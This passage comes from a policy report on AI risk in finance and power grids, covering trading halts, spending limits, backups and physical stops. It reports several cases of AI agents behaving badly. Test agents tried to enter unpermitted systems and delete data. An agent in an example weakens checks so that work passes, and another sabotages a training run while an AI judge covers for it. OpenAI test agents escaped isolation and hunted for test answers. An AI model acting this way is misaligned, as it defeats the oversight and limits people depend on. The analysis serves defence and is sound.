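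Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank would test for herding, in which traders follow each other into the same trades. The Bank of England's Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, puts language models in charge of investments in a simulated market to see how they behave. In July the Bank was still describing the project's aims and reported no results. A useful experiment would compare agents that all run one model with agents that run models from several developers, and then change the agents' instructions. If agents with different instructions still sold together, telling each firm to write its own instructions would not prevent herding.

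The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 sound practices on 15 October, advising firms to assess each use of AI, test it, supervise it in proportion to its risk and manage their dependence on suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Board's report, in which a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found the problem before anybody was harmed, which is a good argument for testing. However, tests of one firm's agents cannot show what would happen if attackers manipulated agents at 50 firms at once.

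The practices are voluntary and mostly address individual firms. This works for problems that a firm can see and has reason to fix, but not for supplier concentration. A bank that picks the best and cheapest model is making a sensible choice, but it neither sees nor bears the extra risk to everyone else when 40 other banks do the same. Adrian and colleagues recommend that governments track these shared dependencies and supervise the most important suppliers directly. Britain already has a legal regime for critical suppliers, but in July the Bank of England was still stressing the need to put it into practice. Until regulators know which banks rely on which models, they can't tell whether the financial system has dozens of independent fraud screens or only a few.

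### Halting trades and limiting payments

As with infusion pumps and driverless taxis, the loss from an attack is easier to limit than the chance of one. A trading halt stops the damage while people work out what is happening. Breeden suggests studying circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

A halt also stops people who need to sell for good reasons, such as a pension fund that has to pay its members. Suppose each needless halt costs investors £20 million and a crash would cost them £2 billion. The halts are worthwhile if at least one in 100 prevents a crash. That is an easy test to pass, but it leaves out any trouble the halts themselves cause. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and an attacker who wanted to close the market could try to trigger one.

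Market-wide halts also come too late for a firm like Knight, whose trades were ruinous for it but did not bring down the whole market. A limit on the firm's own losses would have worked better. At Knight's average rate of loss, a $20 million limit would have stopped it in about two minutes. However, a healthy firm may reach such a limit on a volatile day and have to stop trading when its customers most need to trade. Firms can reduce this risk by letting a person raise the limit, provided that person has time to look at the trades and cannot simply click through a warning.

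Spending limits will matter more as AI agents start to pay for things. Breeden says that consumers have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, but companies are working to automate payment too. A limit for each customer does little against a compromise of the model they all use. If a million customers each let an agent spend up to £200 a day, whoever controls the model could take £200 million in a day without exceeding any customer's limit.

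A second limit, on the agents' total spending, would help. Suppose the agents normally spend £10 million a day between them, and the payment network pauses them all once the total reaches £20 million. A thief could then take at most £20 million in a day. If the agents save customers £30 million a year in fraud and mistakes, the break-even probability for a one-day theft of £200 million is 15 percent a year. With the limit, the service would be worth having even if a £20 million theft happened more than once a year. The network would sometimes pause honest shoppers' agents before Christmas, but if those pauses cost £2 million a year, customers would still keep most of the gain.

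A patient thief could stay below the limit and take £10 million a day for a month, or £300 million in total. The limit therefore has to be combined with quick detection, which depends partly on customers checking their statements. Some of them will stop checking if the agent is usually right.

### Keeping a substitute ready

A second supplier limits the loss from an outage, but a bank has to pay for a backup that mostly sits idle. Suppose the bank's AI saves it £30 million a year and a long outage would cost £100 million. For £6 million a year, a fifth of what the AI saves, the bank can keep a substitute ready that would cut the cost of an outage to £20 million. The substitute saves £80 million in each long outage, so it pays for itself if long outages happen more often than about once every 13 years (6/80, or 7.5 percent a year).

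This assumes that the substitute still works when the main system fails. It won't if both run in the same data centre and the power goes out, or if both use the same model and its developer suspends it. The bank should therefore ask what each supplier depends on, including its own suppliers. It should also use the substitute regularly to confirm that the switch works. If it does so for four days a year and the substitute catches 10 percent less fraud, the bank loses only about a thousandth of its yearly gain from fraud detection.

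For payments, the substitute could be another bank. Breeden asks whether regulators should want systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, and points to Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a model. Customers could then withdraw cash or pay for food while their own bank was offline. But connecting banks would create another shared system, and an attacker who controlled it might reach all of them. The shared system should therefore be able to make only small, basic payments.

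The cheapest substitute is often employees who can still do the work. They can't screen millions of payments, but they could check the largest ones and answer customers whose accounts the software had frozen. DIGIT notes that the Financial Stability Board lists loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. A bank that dismisses its fraud investigators adds their salaries to its routine gain, but if it can't hire replacements quickly, it increases the loss from a failed supplier by much more.

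### Rebuilding after an attack

A compromise is harder to recover from than a power outage because the bank also has to decide which of its records it can trust. In the speech on crisis preparedness, the chair of the Single Resolution Board describes a bank whose customers are withdrawing money just as an attack has made its data unreliable. The authorities may be unable to tell whether the bank can still pay what it owes. If they wait for better data, it could collapse, but if they close it, they could destroy a healthy bank.

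Breeden and the Bank's report raise the possibility of requiring important firms to be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines. Preparing for this is slow and expensive, and the rebuild works only if the bank has kept clean copies out of the attacker's reach. A bank that copies its records every hour may lose up to an hour of payments. Copying them every minute would reduce that loss but give the bank more copies to check to find out when the attacker got in.

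Adrian and colleagues put more weight on dividing networks into compartments, so that an intruder who enters one part cannot reach the rest. They admit that these controls can be costly and hard to introduce. For AI, this means a model that screens payments should not be able to send them, and a model that answers customers should not be able to change their records. These restrictions make daily work somewhat less convenient, but they reduce how much a bank has to rebuild after an incident. They work against both thieves and agents that have misunderstood their task.

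Restoring an AI model is harder than restoring a ledger. If somebody planted a hidden behaviour during training, last night's backup will contain it, and so may every copy the supplier has sold. The bank would need an older model or one from another developer, with a record of where it came from. If the model detects fraud, an older version will miss some of the newest tricks, so the bank would have to accept more ordinary fraud for a few weeks while it found a replacement it could trust.

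## AI in power grids and industrial control

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as power plants, pipelines and waterworks. A compromise there can directly kill or injure people and can burst a boiler, harm that can't be undone by restoring a clean copy, as a bank can do with its records. These industries also have long experience building protections that work even when the main computer is wrong.

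### Controllers, operators and safety systems

In a steam boiler, sensors measure the pressure and temperature. A small industrial computer, called a controller, reads them many times a second and adjusts the fuel valve. Operators in a control room watch many controllers on their screens and change the targets when necessary. Other computers store the plant's readings and plan maintenance, and the company's business network handles orders and bills.

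A boiler that could explode needs a separate safety system with its own pressure sensor, logic and valve. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, this system cuts off the fuel, whatever the main controller commands. It protects the plant against a broken sensor, a programming mistake or a hijacked controller, but only as long as it stays separate. In 2017, attackers who had broken into a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware, later named Triton, on its safety controllers. The plant shut down safely, but the attackers had reached the equipment meant to limit the damage they could do.

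An electricity grid has no harmless off state, unlike a boiler, which can be made safe by cutting off its fuel. Generators must match customers' power use second by second. Automatic switches can disconnect a damaged line almost instantly, but its power then flows through other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Switching everything off would protect the equipment but leave hospitals on emergency generators. Utilities face a smaller version of this choice in fire season. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for electricity companies from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that a live line may start a deadly wildfire, but cutting the power endangers medically vulnerable people.

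### What AI does there now

The table shows typical uses of AI at each layer of a plant. It follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI, CISA's Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries.

| Layer | Equipment | Typical use of AI |
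|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Spotting abnormal readings, balancing loads |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Warning of early equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting repairs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing exported plant data |

The AI closest to the machinery is mostly small predictive models with narrow tasks, while language models usually stay on the business network, but this is starting to change. The 2026 review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes a move in power systems from models that forecast or optimise to agents that take requests in plain language and run other software.

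GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, is an early example of a system that connects language models to ordinary engineering software (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). The language model turns an engineer's request into commands, the software does the calculations, and the model explains the results. In tests on a standard simulated network with 118 connection points, all six models tested always found the cheapest way to run the generators within the network's limits.

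A second task gave less clear results. A grid should survive the loss of any one line or transformer, so engineers simulate each loss in turn. When Jin and colleagues asked for the five most critical lines, five of the models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported an overload of 165 percent. The researchers suggest it may have found a strain the others missed. If so, the five models that agreed had all left out the most dangerous line. The paper has no reference answer to check the lists against, although ordinary software could simulate all 186 possible losses and rank them.

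A sample session in the paper reports demand of 4,242 megawatts but generation of only 3,868, a gap of almost 9 percent that could not persist on a real grid. The model pointed out the gap, guessed that it was a reporting error and recommended several checks. That is good behaviour in an assistant, but an automatic controller would have had nothing reliable to act on.

Argonne National Laboratory doesn't propose such a controller. In its feature article *GridMind*, Kibaek Kim, one of the system's developers, says it "doesn't replace operators". The French grid operator RTE is similarly cautious. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), by two RTE researchers, describes a testbed where agents run grid studies under human supervision.

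*AgentiGrid* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an agent using four language models matched a simulation designed by people in all 120 sessions. The 3/n rule puts its failure rate on that task below about 2.5 percent, but the task was fairly simple and involved no live equipment.

None of these studies compares AI with human operators controlling a live grid. They show that language models can set up some engineering calculations correctly, which may save engineers time, but not that the models would prevent blackouts or injuries. As with armed police robots, the break-even probability of compromise can't be calculated because the safety gain from routine use hasn't been measured.

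Idaho National Laboratory could help fill this gap. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the laboratory's programme for testing AI on the grid, which can use a full-scale test grid carrying up to 138 kilovolts. At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers keen to sell AI tools acknowledged they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. The article sets out plans but reports no results. A good first experiment would give the same faults to experienced operators and to an AI controller, then repeat the test after someone had secretly tampered with the AI.

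### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners list ten risks, and several of them make each other worse. When a plant changes its process, a model trained on old data becomes less accurate and may raise false alarms, which distract the operators. Operators who rely on the AI can miss problems it fails to detect and forget how to run the equipment by hand. Attackers can manipulate the model or its data to bypass safety measures. If the company has gathered all its plant readings in one place for training, someone who steals them can use them to plan damage to particular machines.

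The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where OT means operational technology. The reasons it gives are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible facts. This wording falls short of a ban, and compliance is voluntary. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, so a language model could still schedule repairs or advise an operator. But an operator who relies on invented advice may make an unsafe decision, a danger that CISA also recognises.

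The guidance asks owners to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- send data out of the plant's network to the AI, without giving the AI permanent access back in;
- set safe operating bounds, and return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set standard;
- log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from a person's;
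- negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features built into suppliers' equipment.

Allowing data to flow only out of the control network is probably the strongest of these protections against a compromise. A hijacked model on the business network could still give false advice, but it couldn't open a valve itself. Manual control is a weaker protection because it depends on staff keeping up their skills.

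CISA says that as a plant's processes mature, its software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. A detector might catch subtle faults that a fixed limit misses, but an attacker may be able to fool it, and an inspector can't easily check which readings it will flag. A plant should therefore keep its fixed limits when it adds anomaly detection.

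### Sorting uses by consequence

Jones and colleagues offer electricity companies a more detailed way to decide how much caution a use of AI needs. Their workbook sorts uses by what would happen if the AI failed or gave wrong answers:

| Consequence | Example | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Predicting when equipment will need repair | Repairs too early or too late |
| Moderate | Controlling customers' smart devices at peak times | Higher costs, uncomfortable customers |
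| High | Detecting wildfires | Deaths, or needless power cuts |
| Highest | Changing grid protection settings without a person | Cascading blackouts before anyone can step in |

They class autonomous grid control as "Future State", meaning it has no significant operational deployments yet. Some uses in the high group are already on the market, including software that coordinates solar panels, batteries and car chargers.

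The workbook also has a scoring form that can understate a serious danger. A company scores the AI use from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories, such as safety, cost and reputation, and a total of 15 or less counts as low risk. A repair robot that could electrocute a worker might get 5 points for safety, 3 for cost, 3 for reputation and none for anything else. Its total of 11 would count as low risk and not require the deeper analysis, although the workbook's own catalogue puts such robots in the high group. Requiring that analysis whenever any category scores 5 would be a simple correction.

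A classification based mainly on errors can also miss what an attacker could do. Jones and colleagues rate the control of customers' devices as moderate partly because the effect on each customer is limited. But if one system controls chargers and heaters in 500,000 homes, each using 4 kilowatts, a hijacker could switch 2,000 megawatts on or off at once, the output of two large power plants. Companies should therefore rate each use twice, once for the errors they expect and once for the worst an attacker with full control could do.

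### Operators who have a future to lose

The usual answer to these dangers is to put a person in charge of the AI. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (August 2026), by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why that person matters. The paper is about scientific computing, but its argument also applies to power plants.

In his example, an AI agent has to fix a failed physics simulation. It can make the program finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the check that revealed the problem. The equivalent in a plant would be an agent that keeps a turbine running by raising its vibration alarm threshold. A human operator tempted to do this knows that an inquiry could end his career, and this affects his decision. An AI agent has no career to lose. Its owners can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, but that does not deter it beforehand.

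DeBardeleben agrees that the law should punish the company instead of the agent, but notes that a fine affects the agent only through the controls the company has already put in place. He also considers giving AI systems something to lose, but warns that they might then resist shutdown or hide their faults.

The contractors who ran Victoria's speed cameras feared penalties for admitting mistakes, so the threat of punishment can delay bad news as well as prevent misconduct. That threat does even less to deter a foreign intruder whom no court can reach. DeBardeleben has identified a real difference between human operators and AI agents, but nobody has measured how many accidents operators' fear of losing their jobs prevents.

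His remedy, which doesn't depend on that number, is never to let the process that proposes an action be its only approver. One AI component drafts a change, and another examines it together with the original evidence. Sensitive changes need further approval, and the component that carries them out has only the permissions it needs. Later, an auditor reviews the whole series of changes to see whether the agent has gained authority or its checks have weakened.

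### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI had reduced the agents' usual safeguards. It ran the agents in an isolated environment, but they escaped through a shared service that supplied software packages, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers (OpenAI, 2026).

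Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible for the intrusion. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, and its logs contained more than 17,000 events. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. When staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an openly available model on their own computers instead. A power company that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that its tools won't block requests to analyse an attack.

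In a later technical report, OpenAI dated the compromise to 11–13 July and attributed most of it to a research model it had never meant to release. Part of the cause was that some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

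This incident is a good test of whether separation works. The agents were in separate test runs, but they left each other messages and stolen credentials in the shared package service. A plant could make the same mistake by letting its AI, main controller and safety system all depend on one maintenance computer. Like the Claude incidents, the incident was not a compromise in the sense used here, and it involved no industrial equipment.

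People also had chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity from the same test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package service and took it offline. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents began to get out through a different flaw a day later.

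OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls. It also tested the reviewing model it offers to customers on the agents' recorded actions, and found that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. That supports DeBardeleben's remedy, though the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI was testing its own product on an incident it already understood.

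### When the approver fails too

DeBardeleben admits that the safeguards in his remedy can fail together, and that one faulty tool can mislead several components at once. He cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge that reviewed the record didn't report the sabotage, because it shared the objection.

A person with separate information may help more than a second model. If an AI agent supplies a false pressure reading to justify opening a steam valve, a worker can check the mechanical gauge on the pipe. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves.

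Human approvers get tired. If an agent proposes 300 changes in an eight-hour shift, an operator who did nothing else would have 96 seconds for each. After months in which nearly every proposal was sound, the operator will probably approve most of them unread. If the operator properly checks only 30 of the 300, chosen at random, a malicious change has a 90 percent chance of being approved unchecked. CISA's guidance warns about overloaded operators but gives no measurements, so a plant should test its own operators by adding harmless fake errors to the queue.

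A plant could require an operator's approval only for changes outside an agreed range. That might leave the operator six changes to review per shift, with 80 minutes for each. But a hijacked agent could then make any change within the range without approval. Some grid decisions also have to be made within milliseconds, which is too fast for human approval. In both cases, the equipment has to be safe whatever the agent does within its permitted range.

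### A limit that software can't change

A hypothetical dam, with invented numbers, shows how a physical limit can provide this safety. An AI system controls the dam's gates, and its better timing prevents 5 flood deaths a year downstream. The river channel can carry 1,000 cubic metres of water a second, but the gates can release 3,000. If an attacker opened them all at night, 1,000 people would drown. If we ignore the chance that someone compromises the human operators, the break-even probability of such an attack is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent a year.

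Engineers now bolt steel stops to the gates, limiting their combined release to 900 cubic metres a second. An attacker can still make the river rise suddenly, which might drown 10 people on its banks, but the water stays in the channel. The attacker could also close every gate during heavy rain, so the dam needs an overflow channel without gates to carry away excess water.

On the few days a year when the dam must release more than 900 cubic metres a second, a crew disconnects the AI, removes the stops and works the gates by hand. Suppose this sacrifices a fifth of the gain, leaving 4 lives saved a year:

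| | Without stops | With stops |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year | 5 | 4 |
| Deaths in the worst attack | 1,000 | 10 |
| Break-even probability per year | 0.5% | 40% |
| Expected deaths from attacks, at a 5% yearly chance | 50 | 0.5 |

At a 5 percent yearly chance of compromise, the system causes ten times as many deaths as it prevents without the stops, but prevents eight times as many as it causes with them. A remote attacker's skill makes no difference, as with a mechanical stop on an infusion pump. The owners still need to protect the dam against people who can get to it in person, and make sure the crew puts the stops back after each flood.

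Operators cannot fit an emergency stop to a whole grid, and shutting the grid down is not a safe fallback. Jones and colleagues suggest that a failing AI system might return to conservative fixed rules instead of halting. Grid operators can also limit how much power one AI system can shift. They already keep reserves, perhaps 1,000 megawatts, in case a large power plant fails, but the hijacked chargers and heaters could add twice that much demand at once. If each device had a simple circuit, unalterable by software updates, that made it wait a random time of up to 30 minutes before switching on, demand would rise by about 67 megawatts a minute, and operators would have time to start other generators. The delay would hardly matter on an ordinary evening, when the system shifts demand over several hours.
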